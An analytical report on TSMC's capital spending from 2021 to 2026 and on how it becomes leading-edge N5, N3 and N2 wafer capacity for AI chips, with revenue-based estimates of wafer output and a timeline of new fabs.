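# TSMC's capital spending and its leading-edge wafer capacity for AI chips

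## How TSMC's spending becomes chip-making capacity

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, which means it makes chips that other firms, such as Nvidia and AMD, design, and sells none of its own. It makes more than 90% of the advanced logic chips (those that compute rather than store data) in AI servers, according to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. The supply of AI chips in 2029 therefore depends heavily on what TSMC is building now.

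TSMC makes its advanced chips on wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 mm across. Each wafer carries many copies of one chip, and the yield is the share of them that work. In a hypothetical example, a wafer with room for 60 large AI chips and a yield of 70% gives 42 working chips. The capacity of a chip factory, or fab, is usually given as the number of wafers it can process in a month. At the same yield, a fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers per month could make 840,000 of these chips a month if it made nothing else.

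A node is a generation of manufacturing process. TSMC's three newest in volume production are N5, N3 and N2. The press usually calls them 5, 3 and 2 nanometre, though the numbers no longer measure any part of the chip. Each name covers a family of variants. The next full node, A14, should reach volume production in 2028.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the cash a company spends on factories, tools and other long-lived assets. Each January, TSMC announces a range for the year's capex, called guidance, which it may later revise. It raised its 2026 guidance to $60–64 billion in July (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026) and left it unchanged in October (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

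### From a forecast to a finished wafer

TSMC's spending starts with an estimate of future demand. Its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company now has to engage with customers at least two to three years ahead. TSMC asks chip designers what they will need, then asks the designers' own customers, mostly the cloud companies that run data centres. Some of those customers have begun asking TSMC directly for capacity.

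TSMC checks its customers' forecasts rather than simply adding them up. Wei told analysts on TSMC's July call that he believes each customer, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives are aggressive by profession. Adding up the forecasts would also count the same data-centre order twice if two rival designers both expected to win it. Wei said in July that TSMC was checking that the data centres existed by looking at buildings, locations and racks, to make sure that its chips would not end up in inventory. By October it had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply in the United States, according to *台积电法说会* (张), a Chinese transcript of that month's earnings call. TSMC also assesses the cloud companies' spending plans and finances, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026), a report on the same call.

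Caution at this stage is sensible, since a fab without orders is a very expensive mistake. But caution can also leave TSMC short of capacity years later, because spending in 2026 cannot make up for a fab that was not started in 2023. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, 박 reports, and the company expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

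Then TSMC needs a site. In Taiwan, it reserves its land for the newest node where it can, because the engineers who develop a process have to work closely with the fab that first runs it, as Wei explained in April on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Local landowners can delay these fabs. Leong (2026) reports in *TSMC Reboots 1.4nm Chip Fab Plan As Local Resistance Evaporates* that opposition from some of them held up a planned Taiwanese hub for 1.4 nm chips until they changed their minds in 2026. In Arizona, delays are more likely to come from permits. In January, TSMC was still applying for permission to start building its fourth fab there.

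Next, builders put up the shell, fit out a cleanroom (a sealed hall with filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip), and bring in power, purified water and gases. Electricity is a constraint. When an analyst asked on TSMC's January call whether data centres would have enough of it, Wei said he worried first about electricity in Taiwan, which TSMC needs in order to expand.

A finished building has no capacity until TSMC fills it with tools, the machines that print, etch, coat and inspect the wafers. Most of the money goes on these tools, and TSMC spends it late in the project. For a proposed $22.6 billion project in Texas, TSMC has budgeted $14 billion, or 62%, for tools and equipment, according to *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026). Most of that spending is planned for 2030, a year before production begins.

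Equipment supply can delay new capacity at this stage. In April Wei said TSMC was pulling in all the equipment it could and was still short. In July Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, said he foresaw no bottlenecks because TSMC plans with its toolmakers well in advance. By October, according to 张's transcript, he was describing equipment supply as tight but still said that TSMC plans ahead. This suggests less slack than in the summer, though I don't read it as quite a contradiction.

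Arizona's second fab gives an idea of how long the tool stage lasts. TSMC had finished the building by January 2026, but tools were not due to start moving in until the fourth quarter, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. TSMC expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, at least about a year and a half after the building was finished.

A new chip-making process takes time to reach full production after volume production begins. During this ramp, engineers track down defects, raise the yield and bring more tools into use. N2 entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025 but accounted for only 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. Persistent defects or material shortages can slow a ramp. In April, with supplies from the Middle East in doubt, TSMC told investors that it had several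 suppliers and safety stocks for gases such as helium, and that Taiwan's government had secured liquefied natural gas through at least May. It expected no near-term disruption.

Finished wafers from the fab still need testing and packaging before their chips can go into a server, and packaging capacity is also in short supply.

### How long the whole process takes

On TSMC's January call, Wei said that a new fab generally takes two to three years to build. He said the 2026 budget would therefore add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and a little in 2027, and was mainly meant to add supply in 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC has to get more wafers from its existing fabs by raising productivity and converting older lines.

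Wei gave a figure of one to two years for the ramp. He was talking about a customer's product after approval, so applying the figure to a whole fab is an approximation, but a fair one, since a fab fills up as its customers' products ramp.

Suppose TSMC breaks ground on a fab in January 2026. If construction takes two years and the ramp to full output takes one, the fab reaches full output in January 2029. If construction takes three years and the ramp takes two, it does so in January 2031. Some wafers come out earlier, starting in 2028 in the fast case and 2029 in the slow one.

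Actual projects can be faster or slower than the rule. In October 2026 TSMC announced an extra 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028, according to Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. That is only 15 to 20 months after the announcement, though TSMC already has a cluster of fabs in Tainan and may have started preparing earlier. The Texas project, on a new site, would take more than four years from filing to first production.

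Wei also said on TSMC's July call that it takes more than five years to develop a technology and a product, prepare the capacity and ramp it up, and five to seven years for A14. These longer figures are easy to confuse with the construction time, but they include the research that comes before a production fab.

Because the stages overlap, a single year's capex pays for fabs at very different points in development. Chen reports that in mid-2026 TSMC had one Arizona fab ramping up, a second waiting for tools, a third under construction and a fourth at site preparation. Dividing a year's spending by the wafer capacity added that year therefore doesn't give a meaningful cost per wafer of capacity.

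### Where a $62 billion budget goes

TSMC divides its 2026 budget into three broad categories. At the $62 billion midpoint they come to the following amounts.

| Category | Share of budget | Amount at $62 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced process technologies | 70–80% | $43.4–49.6 billion |
| Specialty technologies | about 10% | about $6.2 billion |
| Advanced packaging, testing, mask-making and other | 10–20% | $6.2–12.4 billion |

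When TSMC reports revenue, "advanced" means 7 nm and below, which includes more than N3 and N2. TSMC uses specialty technologies to make products such as image sensors and car chips. Masks are the plates that carry the circuit pattern for each layer of a chip.

TSMC set the ranges wide on purpose. Wei said in July that the company moves money between wafer fabs and packaging as bottlenecks appear, and that testers had recently run short because some customers' products needed more testing. The percentages were the same in January, when the budget's midpoint was $8 billion lower.

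Only part of TSMC's capital spending is for AI chips. Spending on specialty technologies goes largely to other markets, and the advanced fabs also make many phone processors. Smartphones brought in 29% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, while AI accelerators, the data-centre chips that train and run AI models, brought in a high-teens percentage. High-performance computing brought in 58%, but this is a poor measure of AI revenue because it also includes PC processors.

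Applying the accelerators' share of 2025 revenue to the 2026 budget would understate AI's share of the spending. Revenue in 2025 came from fabs that TSMC paid for years earlier, while the 2026 budget is for capacity in 2028 and beyond. In January, TSMC forecast that accelerator revenue would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, against about 25% for the whole company. When an analyst asked in July what was driving the higher spending and sales, Wei replied that it was all AI-related, but AI can account for most of the increase in spending without accounting for most of the total.

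### Why a dollar buys less capacity at each node

Huang said in January that 1,000 wafers per month of capacity requires "substantially higher" capex at N2 than at N3, and that A14 will require even more. He gave no dollar figures. He attributed the increase to more expensive tools and a more complex process. A more complex process puts each wafer through more steps, which take more machine time, so the same monthly output needs more machines, each at a higher price.

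If, for illustration, a unit of capacity cost 25% more at the new node than at the old one, the same budget would buy 20% less capacity.

Building abroad and inflation both raise the cost of adding capacity. Asked in July why the 2026 budget had gone up, Wei cited customer demand first and rising tool prices second. Some of the increase therefore added no capacity, though TSMC has not disclosed how much.

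A dollar of spending can add as much computing capacity as before even if it adds fewer wafers, because each newer wafer can do more computing. TSMC expects A14 to fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area than N2, and to run 10–15% faster at the same power. Wei accepts that the cost per transistor may be rising, but argues that performance improves by more than cost. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but customers want more N2 than TSMC can make, even at a higher price than N3.

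## Annual capital expenditure from 2021 to 2026, planned and actual

TSMC's capital expenditure rose from $17.24 billion in 2020 to $40.9 billion in 2025, and the company plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026. Spending peaked in 2022, fell for two years while demand for AI chips was growing rapidly, and did not exceed its 2022 level until 2025. Some analysts therefore blame TSMC's caution for the current shortage of AI chips.

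The table shows TSMC's first guidance for each year, its later revisions and what it spent, in billions of US dollars. Capital intensity is capex divided by the same year's revenue.

| Year | First guidance | Later revisions | Actual capex | Revenue | Capital intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25–28 | April: about 30 | 30.0 | 56.8 | 52.8% |
| 2022 | 40–44 | July: near 40; October: about 36 | 36.29 | 75.9 | 47.8% |
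| 2023 | 32–36 | July: near 32; October: about 32 | 30.45 | 69.3 | 43.9% |
| 2024 | 28–32 | July: 30–32; October: slightly above 30 | 29.76 | 90.1 | 33.0% |
| 2025 | 38–42 | October: 40–42 | 40.9 | 122 | 33.5% |
| 2026 | 52–56 | April: near 56; July: 60–64 | 40.6 in nine months | about 176 (forecast) | 34–36% (forecast) |

On TSMC's January 2026 call, Huang put capex at $167 billion for the previous five years and $101 billion for the previous three. The table's annual figures agree, adding up to $167.4 billion and $101.1 billion.

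### The 2021 plan and the 2022 peak

In January 2021, TSMC forecast capital spending of $25–28 billion for the year, up to 62% more than it had spent in 2020 (Taipei Times, 2021). On 1 April, it announced that it would invest about $100 billion over three years. Companies rarely publish plans that far ahead, and Taipei Times (2021) described this one as an attempt to calm customers during a global chip shortage. TSMC said it was investing because 5G and high-performance computing would drive several years of strong demand and the pandemic had sped up the shift to digital services.

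Two weeks later TSMC raised its 2021 capex guidance to about $30 billion and spent that amount, according to the transcript in AllMind's *TSM Q4 2021 Earnings Call*. Swarajya reports that revenue that year was $56.82 billion, so capex equaled more than half of revenue.

TSMC's capex from 2021 to 2023 was $96.7 billion, close to its three-year target of $100 billion. The plan also covered some research and development, although SemiWiki reported at the time that most of the money was for capex. Research cost TSMC about $5.5 billion in 2022 alone, so capex and research together passed $100 billion. SemiWiki had expected capex alone to pass that amount, on the grounds that TSMC tends to be conservative with its numbers.

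TSMC planned to spend $40–44 billion in 2022. By the summer, its toolmakers were running late, so some of that spending would slip into 2023, Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2022 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2022). The toolmakers were themselves short of chips, so TSMC identified the chips delaying its tools and gave them priority in its own fabs.

In October 2022, TSMC cut its guidance for the year to about $36 billion. According to its *Q3 2022 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2022), about half of the cut was due to late tools and half to a weaker outlook. Phone and PC sales had softened and some customers had delayed products. This left 7 nm lines underused, so TSMC reduced its spending on that node. At N3, however, customers wanted more wafers than TSMC could make, partly because the tools were late.

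TSMC's actual capital expenditure in 2022 was $36.29 billion, according to TelecomLead's *TSMC plans capital expenditure of $32-36 bn for 2023*. Patel (2023), in *TSMC Says They Will Sidestep The Recession*, put the year's revenue at $75.88 billion, up 33.5%. Capital expenditure reached a record but fell as a share of revenue.

### Lower spending in 2023 and 2024, then a rise

TSMC's initial guidance for 2023 capital expenditure was $32–36 billion (TSMC, 2023). Huang attributed the tighter budget to near-term uncertainties, according to AllMind's *TSM Q4 2022 Earnings Call*.

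In October 2022 Wei forecast that revenue would grow in 2023, but it fell by 8.7% as customers used up the chips they had in stock. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, dropped from 62.2% in the last quarter of 2022 to 54.1% in the second quarter of 2023. *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023) attributes the last part of that drop mainly to underused capacity and higher electricity prices. TSMC lowered its capex guidance to the bottom of the range but spent even less, $30.45 billion.

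Capex slipped again in 2024, to $29.76 billion, while revenue grew by 30%. But spending rose sharply at the end of the year. TSMC spent $11.23 billion in the fourth quarter, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Projects Q1 Gross Margin to Hold Steady at 58%* (2025), up from an average of $6.2 billion a quarter over the first three. That was also more than the 2025 quarterly average of $10.2 billion.

TSMC forecast capital spending of $38–42 billion for 2025. In October it raised the bottom of the range to $40 billion, citing very strong AI-related demand, according to the transcript published by Stock Alarm. It spent $40.9 billion, 37% more than in 2024. Revenue grew by 35.9%, so capital spending as a share of revenue barely changed.

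### How far guidance has missed

TSMC's actual capital expenditure was 13% above the midpoint of its first guidance in 2021, 14% below it in 2022, 10% below in 2023, 1% below in 2024 and 2% above in 2025. Spending was within the first guidance range only in 2024 and 2025.

TSMC spent more than planned in 2021, when demand was stronger than it expected, and less when demand weakened and tools arrived late, so these misses do not suggest a consistent bias. It looks likely to exceed its original plan again in 2026, since the midpoint of the current range is 15% above the midpoint in January.

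Guidance from October is much more reliable, though it can still be too high. Actual capex was 1% above it in 2022, 5% below in 2023, slightly below in 2024, and within the range in 2025.

### Spending in 2026

TSMC has raised its revenue forecast on every call since January and its capex guidance on two of those calls. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Call | Guidance for 2026 capex | Forecast 2026 revenue growth | Capex in the latest quarter | Revenue in the latest quarter |
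|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 52–56 | close to 30% | 11.5 | 33.7 |
| April | towards the high end of 52–56 | above 30% | 11.1 | 35.9 |
| July | 60–64 | slightly above 40% | 15.7 | 40.2 |
| October | 60–64 | about 44% | 13.8 | 46.7 |

Asked on TSMC's April call what had changed since January, Wei cited strong demand, especially for AI and high-performance computing, and TSMC's push for earlier equipment deliveries. In July, TSMC also cited new demand from agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Morningstar linked July's increase to the large cloud companies, which had raised their own 2027 budgets.

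TSMC spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025. To meet its guidance, it must spend $19.4–23.4 billion in the fourth quarter. That is 24–49% more than it spent in the second quarter, the highest quarterly total so far this year.

That is a big jump, but there is a precedent in 2024. The fourth quarter would account for 32–37% of the year's capex, compared with 38% in 2024 and 28% in 2025. If TSMC only matched its second-quarter spending, the year's total would be $56.3 billion, well below the range. The obvious risk is that tools arrive late, as they did in 2022, and Huang described equipment supply as tight this October. Late tools would mostly push spending into 2027, but they could also delay some wafers.

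TSMC's board approved a capital budget of about $40.93 billion on 10 November, the main news since the October call. 金融界's *台积电董事会批准约409.27亿美元资本预算 用于长期产能扩张* (2026) reports that the budget covers advanced chip-making capacity, packaging, specialty and older processes, and fab construction, as well as research equipment and routine capital spending for 2027. The board regularly approves such budgets to authorise long-term projects, so the amount is neither a forecast of capex for any one year nor an addition to the 2026 guidance. It is close to the $40.9 billion that TSMC spent in 2025 only by coincidence.

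The approvals are still a useful sign of where spending is going. Bank of America's analysts calculate that the total approved in 2026 is 116% higher than in 2025, according to 钛媒体's *美银：预计台积电2027年资本开支或达900亿美元，先进制程扩产加速*. They say 56% of the November budget is for building and upgrading advanced wafer capacity, the highest share since 2022.

### Why record capex is not record capital intensity

At the $62 billion midpoint, TSMC's capex would grow by about 52% in 2026. 张 reports that TSMC expects revenue to grow by about 44%, which would take it from $122 billion to about $176 billion, so capital intensity (capex as a share of revenue) would rise only from 33.5% to about 35%. TSMC would have to spend about $93 billion in 2026 to match the 52.8% of 2021.

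TSMC looks likely to meet the revenue forecast. It took in $122.8 billion in the first three quarters, and its fourth-quarter guidance of $52.3–54.3 billion would bring the full-year total to $175–177 billion.

The July increase in capex also looks smaller relative to revenue. In January, a budget of $54 billion and forecast revenue growth of 30% implied that capex would be 34% of revenue. TSMC has since added $8 billion to the budget, but the revenue forecast has also risen, so that share has increased by only about one percentage point.

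Capital intensity is TSMC's capital spending in a given year divided by its revenue that year. It is a poor guide to whether TSMC is building enough capacity, because new fabs take years to bring in revenue. Higher prices also raise revenue, which lowers the ratio without adding any wafers.

### Did TSMC invest too little?

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says the AI boom caught TSMC "flat-footed" and points out that TSMC's capex did not pass its 2022 peak until 2025. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in early 2026 that TSMC's caution was holding back the supply of AI chips.

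TSMC has a reason to build less capacity than its customers would like. It bears most of the cost of a fab that nobody needs, whereas its customers also lose sales if it builds too few. Few of them can take their orders elsewhere, because TSMC dominates the manufacture of AI chips.

The timing supports the critics, because fabs take so long to build that the capacity available in 2026 depends heavily on decisions made in 2023 and 2024, when spending was low. In 2022 and 2023 together, TSMC spent $9.3 billion less than the combined midpoints of its first guidance for those years. If it had kept capital intensity at the 2022 level, its capex in 2024 would have been about $43 billion instead of $30 billion.

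TSMC could have afforded more capital expenditure in 2024. It had about NT$870 billion (roughly $27 billion) left after that year's capex, and it paid less than half of that in dividends.

Short-term conditions affected TSMC's spending, although the company had told investors in July 2022 that its capacity planning was "always based on the long-term structural market demand profile, not near-term factors". In October 2022 it cut its budget, partly because the medium-term outlook had weakened, and in January 2023 it cited near-term uncertainties when it set a lower budget.

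The decisions of 2022 and early 2023 were reasonable given what TSMC knew. Its 7 nm lines were underused, and its revenue forecast for 2023 proved too optimistic even after the cut in spending. Not all of the missing $9.3 billion would have gone into capacity for AI chips. Part of the 2022 cut was to 7 nm spending, and part was for tools that TSMC wanted but could not get on time.

The charge that TSMC underinvested seems strongest for 2024. In January of that year, about a year into the AI boom, TSMC's first guidance was $4 billion lower at the midpoint than its first guidance for 2023. TSMC did have to weigh AI demand against a weak market for phones and PCs, but the jump in its spending at the end of 2024 suggests that it had changed its mind by then.

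TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, considers building too much capacity a greater danger than building too little. On the company's January 2026 earnings call, he said he was nervous about AI demand and that investing the $52–56 billion planned for 2026 without enough care would be a "big disaster" for TSMC. He had spent months talking to cloud companies, asking for evidence that AI was helping their businesses and checking that they could pay.

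He had also asked the cloud companies about electricity. According to the summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, they said that they had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and that the main bottleneck was now TSMC's wafers. They had an interest in giving that answer, since more capacity at TSMC would mean more chips for them and perhaps lower prices. TSMC's teams have since visited American data centres, which provides better evidence, and 张 reports that the findings so far are good.

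These checks make it less likely that TSMC's chips will sit in warehouses in 2027, but they cannot show whether AI will earn enough to justify the fabs TSMC is paying for now, many of which will not reach full output until 2029 or later.

The 2023 slump gives some idea of what a mistake would cost. Revenue fell by 8.7% and gross margin fell about eight percentage points from its peak, but TSMC remained very profitable. A slump in AI demand could hurt it more, because its capital budget is now twice as large and depends more on a single market. But TSMC also has a much larger financial cushion than in 2023, with a gross margin of 66.4% and $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September.

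### The outlook for 2027 and beyond

TSMC has not given a capex figure for any year after 2026. In January, Huang said that capex over the next three years would be "significantly higher" than the $101 billion of the previous three. In July he revised this to "even more significantly higher", but when an analyst asked whether TSMC would publish a three-year plan, as it had in 2021, he said he had no number to share. In October he repeated that the total for 2026–2028 would be far above the previous three years' total.

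This commits TSMC to less than it seems to, because if it spends $60 billion in 2026, it needs only about $41 billion more over the following two years combined to pass the 2023–2025 total of $101 billion. Holding capex at $62 billion a year would bring the 2026–2028 total to $186 billion, 84% more than in 2023–2025.

Analysts expect further growth. In October their average forecast for 2027 was $75 billion, 张 reports, while Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. By mid-November the consensus was about $80 billion, according to 钛媒体. Bank of America forecast $83 billion and thought anything from $80 billion to $90 billion was possible. Morningstar raised its capex forecasts for 2026–2030 by an average of 22% after the July call.

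If TSMC's capex were $90 billion in 2027 and its revenue grew by 30%, to about $229 billion, capex would be 39% of revenue, a smaller share than in 2023. If revenue stayed at $176 billion, the share would be 51%, almost as high as in 2021.

TSMC's January guidance has differed from its actual capital spending by more than 10% in three of the last five years, so forecasts for 2027 need a wide margin of error. TSMC will probably give its first figure for 2027 in January.

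## How many N5, N3 and N2 wafers TSMC can make

TSMC does not publish how many N5, N3 or N2 wafers it makes. It shipped 15.0 million wafers in 2025, up from 12.9 million in 2024, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). That total covers every node and counts smaller wafers as fractions of a 300 mm wafer. For each node, TSMC reports only the share of wafer revenue, which in the fourth quarter of 2025 was 28% for N3 and 35% for N5.

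Outsiders estimate TSMC's wafer output by dividing its revenue from each node by the price per wafer. For the third quarter of 2026, this gives roughly 200,000 wafers a month at N3, about the same at N5, and perhaps 35,000 to 50,000 at N2. The price is the least certain input, and an error of 10–20% in it would change the wafer count by about as much.

### Capacity, starts and shipments

A fab's actual output can differ from its rated capacity, which is a nominal figure. Wafer starts are the wafers that enter production, and wafers shipped are the finished ones. Suppose a fab rated at 100,000 wafers per month runs at 95% utilisation, so it starts 95,000 this month. An advanced wafer spends roughly three months in the fab, so this month's shipments come from wafers started about three months earlier. If the fab started 85,000 then, it can ship at most 85,000 now.

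TSMC's fabs ran at an average of 96.6% of capacity across all nodes in the second quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). N3 is busier than most. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis in March, forecast that effective utilisation of N3 would pass 100% in the second half of the year. Utilisation can pass 100% because rated capacity assumes a normal pace of work, which a fab can exceed.

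Press reports often don't distinguish capacity from output. In 张's transcript of the October call, Wei expects the N2 family's annual capacity to more than double in 2027. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that Wei expects annual output to double.

TSMC's published capacity figures are too broad to show how many N5, N3 and N2 wafers it can make. Its 2025 annual report gives the combined capacity of its four largest fab sites as more than 13 million wafers, but those sites run processes ranging from 0.13 micrometre, which dates from around 2000, to N3.

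### Estimating wafers from revenue

The research group Epoch AI estimates how many wafers TSMC ships on a node by dividing the node's revenue by the average price of a wafer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a median price of $20,000 for an N3 wafer (range $17,000–22,000), $17,500 for N5 (range $16,000–19,000) and $18,500 for the 4 nm variants of N5. These prices are estimates because TSMC negotiates them privately with each customer.

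The table shows the results for 2025 in thousands of wafers, alongside SemiAnalysis's estimates for N3.

| Quarter of 2025 | N3, Epoch AI | N3, SemiAnalysis | N5, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244 | 215 | 442 |
| Second | 302 | 285 | 533 |
| Third | 332 | 300 | 617 |
| Fourth | 400 | 385 | 576 |
| Whole year | 1,278 | 1,185 | 2,168 |

According to Epoch AI, TSMC shipped an average of 107,000 N3 wafers and 181,000 N5 wafers a month in 2025. N3 shipments rose 79% from 2024, and N5 shipments rose 41%. Together, the two nodes made up about 23% of the wafers TSMC shipped that year but well over half of its wafer revenue.

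Epoch AI's N3 total is about 8% higher than SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI suggests that the cause may be its fixed price of $20,000 per wafer, because the real average changes with the mix of customers and N3 variants. If the real average was higher, dividing by $20,000 gives too many wafers. An average price of about $21,600 would bring the 2025 total down to SemiAnalysis's figure. That is still within Epoch AI's range, so the two estimates are compatible, but it's unclear which is closer to the truth because SemiAnalysis could also have undercounted.

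The figures here are for TSMC alone. Epoch AI also publishes larger figures for world supply, which it calculates by assuming that TSMC makes about 90% of wafers at 5 nm and below.

### The third quarter of 2026

The same method gives an estimate of about 218,000 N3 wafers a month for the third quarter of 2026. TSMC's revenue that quarter was $46.7 billion. If about 85% of that came from wafers, wafer revenue was $39.7 billion. N3's share was 33%, or $13.1 billion, which at $20,000 a wafer is about 655,000 wafers for the quarter.

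The 85% share of revenue from wafers is inferred from 2025 figures. Epoch AI puts N3 revenue in the fourth quarter at $8.01 billion. N3 made up 28% of wafer revenue, so total wafer revenue was about $28.6 billion, or 85% of the company's $33.7 billion. The share was slightly higher in the third quarter, when TSMC (2025) reported revenue of $33.1 billion and Epoch AI's figures imply that wafers brought in 87–88% of it. Much of the rest came from advanced packaging, which was approaching 10% of revenue, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Using 88% for 2026 would raise the N3 estimate to 226,000 wafers a month. If packaging has grown faster than wafers since then, the estimate should come down.

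The price matters more. The next table repeats the calculation for all three nodes.

| Node | Share of wafer revenue | Estimated revenue | Price per wafer | Wafers per month | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | 33% | $13.1 billion | $20,000 | 218,000 | 198,000–257,000 |
| N5 | 28% | $11.1 billion | $17,500 | 212,000 | 195,000–232,000 |
| N2 | 8% | $3.2 billion | $30,000 (assumed) | 35,000 | 35,000–53,000 |

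The ranges for N3 and N5 come from Epoch AI's price ranges. The N2 row is much less certain because its $30,000 price is only illustrative, set 50% above N3's $20,000. N2 wafers cost more than N3 wafers, so the top of the N2 range uses $20,000 as a lower limit on the price.

The N3 estimate is probably too high. The same calculation gives 127,000 wafers a month in the first quarter of 2026 and 171,000 in the second, so output would have grown by 72% between the first quarter and the third. None of TSMC's newly planned N3 fabs was open, and Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC lacked the cleanroom space to simply add N3 tools.

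Some of the growth comes from more wafers. S&P Global found that higher volume was the main reason TSMC's second-quarter results beat forecasts, and that average wafer prices were lower than analysts had expected. But Epoch AI's prices are for 2024 and 2025, so if the N3 price rose in 2026, this calculation would overstate the number of wafers. At $24,000 a wafer, for example, the third-quarter estimate would fall to 182,000 a month. About 200,000 a month is a reasonable working figure for shipments, but not a precise measure of capacity.

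### Getting more N3 wafers out of existing fabs

TSMC is converting N5 tools in Tainan to make N3 wafers. Both nodes use the same basic type of transistor, the FinFET, and can share many machines. N2 uses a new type, the nanosheet, so N5 lines are easier to convert to N3 than to N2.

When TSMC converts N5 capacity to N3, it probably loses more N5 wafers than it gains N3 wafers, because newer processes generally need more steps. If an N3 wafer needed 25% more machine time, tools that could make 10,000 N5 wafers a month would make only 8,000 N3 wafers. At Epoch AI's median prices, the N3 wafers would bring in $160 million a month, compared with $175 million for the N5 wafers they replaced. Such a conversion would make sense only if N3 customers were short of wafers and N5 customers could spare some, or if TSMC could charge more for N3.

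N5 customers may not be able to spare many wafers. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4 nm variant of N5, and Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell chips in 2026 than Rubin chips, their successors on N3. Moving tools from N5 to N3 can therefore leave fewer wafers for Blackwell in order to make more for Rubin.

So far, any loss of N5 capacity is hard to see in TSMC's revenue. N5's share of wafer revenue fell from 36% in the first quarter of 2026 to 28% in the third, but total revenue grew enough to keep N5 revenue at about $11 billion in both quarters. If N5 prices were constant, shipments hardly changed. TSMC may have converted only a small part of its N5 capacity, or it may have made up the loss by running the remaining tools harder. It could also have shipped fewer N5 wafers at higher prices.

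TSMC can also process some of a chip's layers in other fabs, because not every layer needs the newest machines. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC is doing this with some N3 layers, which frees time on the tools in its N3 fabs. This raises N3 output only if those layers were taking up time on the machines that limit it. On its April and July calls, TSMC described a similar policy of flexible support among N7, N5 and N3.

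The remaining gains come from running the same machines more efficiently. To reduce the time tools spend waiting, TSMC is extending its automated wafer-transport systems to connect separate fab areas and using AI to decide which wafer each tool should process next. TSMC does not say how many extra wafers any of these measures has produced.

TSMC told investors in April that it would wind down two old fabs that process smaller wafers and use the space to support leading-edge products.

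### New fabs and their opening dates

TSMC has announced four more N3 fabs, according to 张. The dates below are for the start of volume production.

| Site | Node | Start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | N3 | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | N3 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | N3 | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | N3 | 2028 |

The Arizona date is slightly earlier than planned. In April, TSMC had promised only the second half of 2027.

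TSMC has not said how many wafers a month each of the four fabs will make. If each made 25,000, a hypothetical figure, together they would add 100,000 a month, about half of the current N3 estimate. Little of that capacity would be available in 2027, because a fab takes a year or more to reach full output after it opens.

At N2, TSMC is increasing production in several fab buildings in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan. The forecast that annual capacity will more than double in 2027 covers the whole N2 family, including later variants such as N2P and A16. TSMC would not have to double its tools during 2027 to achieve this, because capacity added partway through one year is available for all of the next. For example, if monthly capacity rose steadily from 20,000 to 60,000 wafers over one year, that year's total would be about 480,000. If monthly capacity then stayed at 60,000, the next year's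 total would be 720,000, or 50% more, with no new tools.

TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction. It plans 13 in Taiwan over the next several years and another five or six abroad. Its plans for Taiwan include advanced packaging plants, so the number of buildings is a poor guide to future wafer output.

### Why TSMC is adding N3 capacity so late

TSMC normally stops expanding a node once it reaches its target capacity, as Wei explained on the April call. The new N3 fabs will open four to six years after the node entered volume production in late 2022. TSMC expects to be producing A14, two full nodes ahead of N3, by 2028.

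The usual practice makes financial sense. Customers with the most demanding products tend to move to the next node, which frees capacity on the old one for others. The old node's tools also become very profitable once TSMC has fully depreciated them, because it no longer records part of their purchase cost as an expense each year. Some N3 tools will reach that point in 2027, just as TSMC starts paying for new ones.

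Wei said that AI demand had persuaded TSMC to make an exception. Chiam and colleagues describe an unusual overlap in demand, with the main families of AI accelerators all moving to N3 at about the same time, while phone and PC makers were still using it. The base dies, or bottom layers, of some high-bandwidth memory stacks are also made on N3. Building N3 fabs in Arizona and Japan lets TSMC keep more of its scarce land in Taiwan for N2 and A14.

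Customers may leave N3 before the new fabs have paid for themselves. Phone makers are already moving to N2, and AI chip designers will follow. TSMC is betting that demand for N3 will last well beyond the current shortage, which seems reasonable because cars and other products adopt advanced nodes later than phones do. But the two fabs due in 2028 are riskier than the one due in early 2027, since they will have less time before AI chips move off N3.

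### Arizona beyond the second fab

In July, TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, which took the total to $265 billion. The new money is for fabs at N2 and below and for advanced packaging plants. Wei said there would probably be four or more, counting both kinds.

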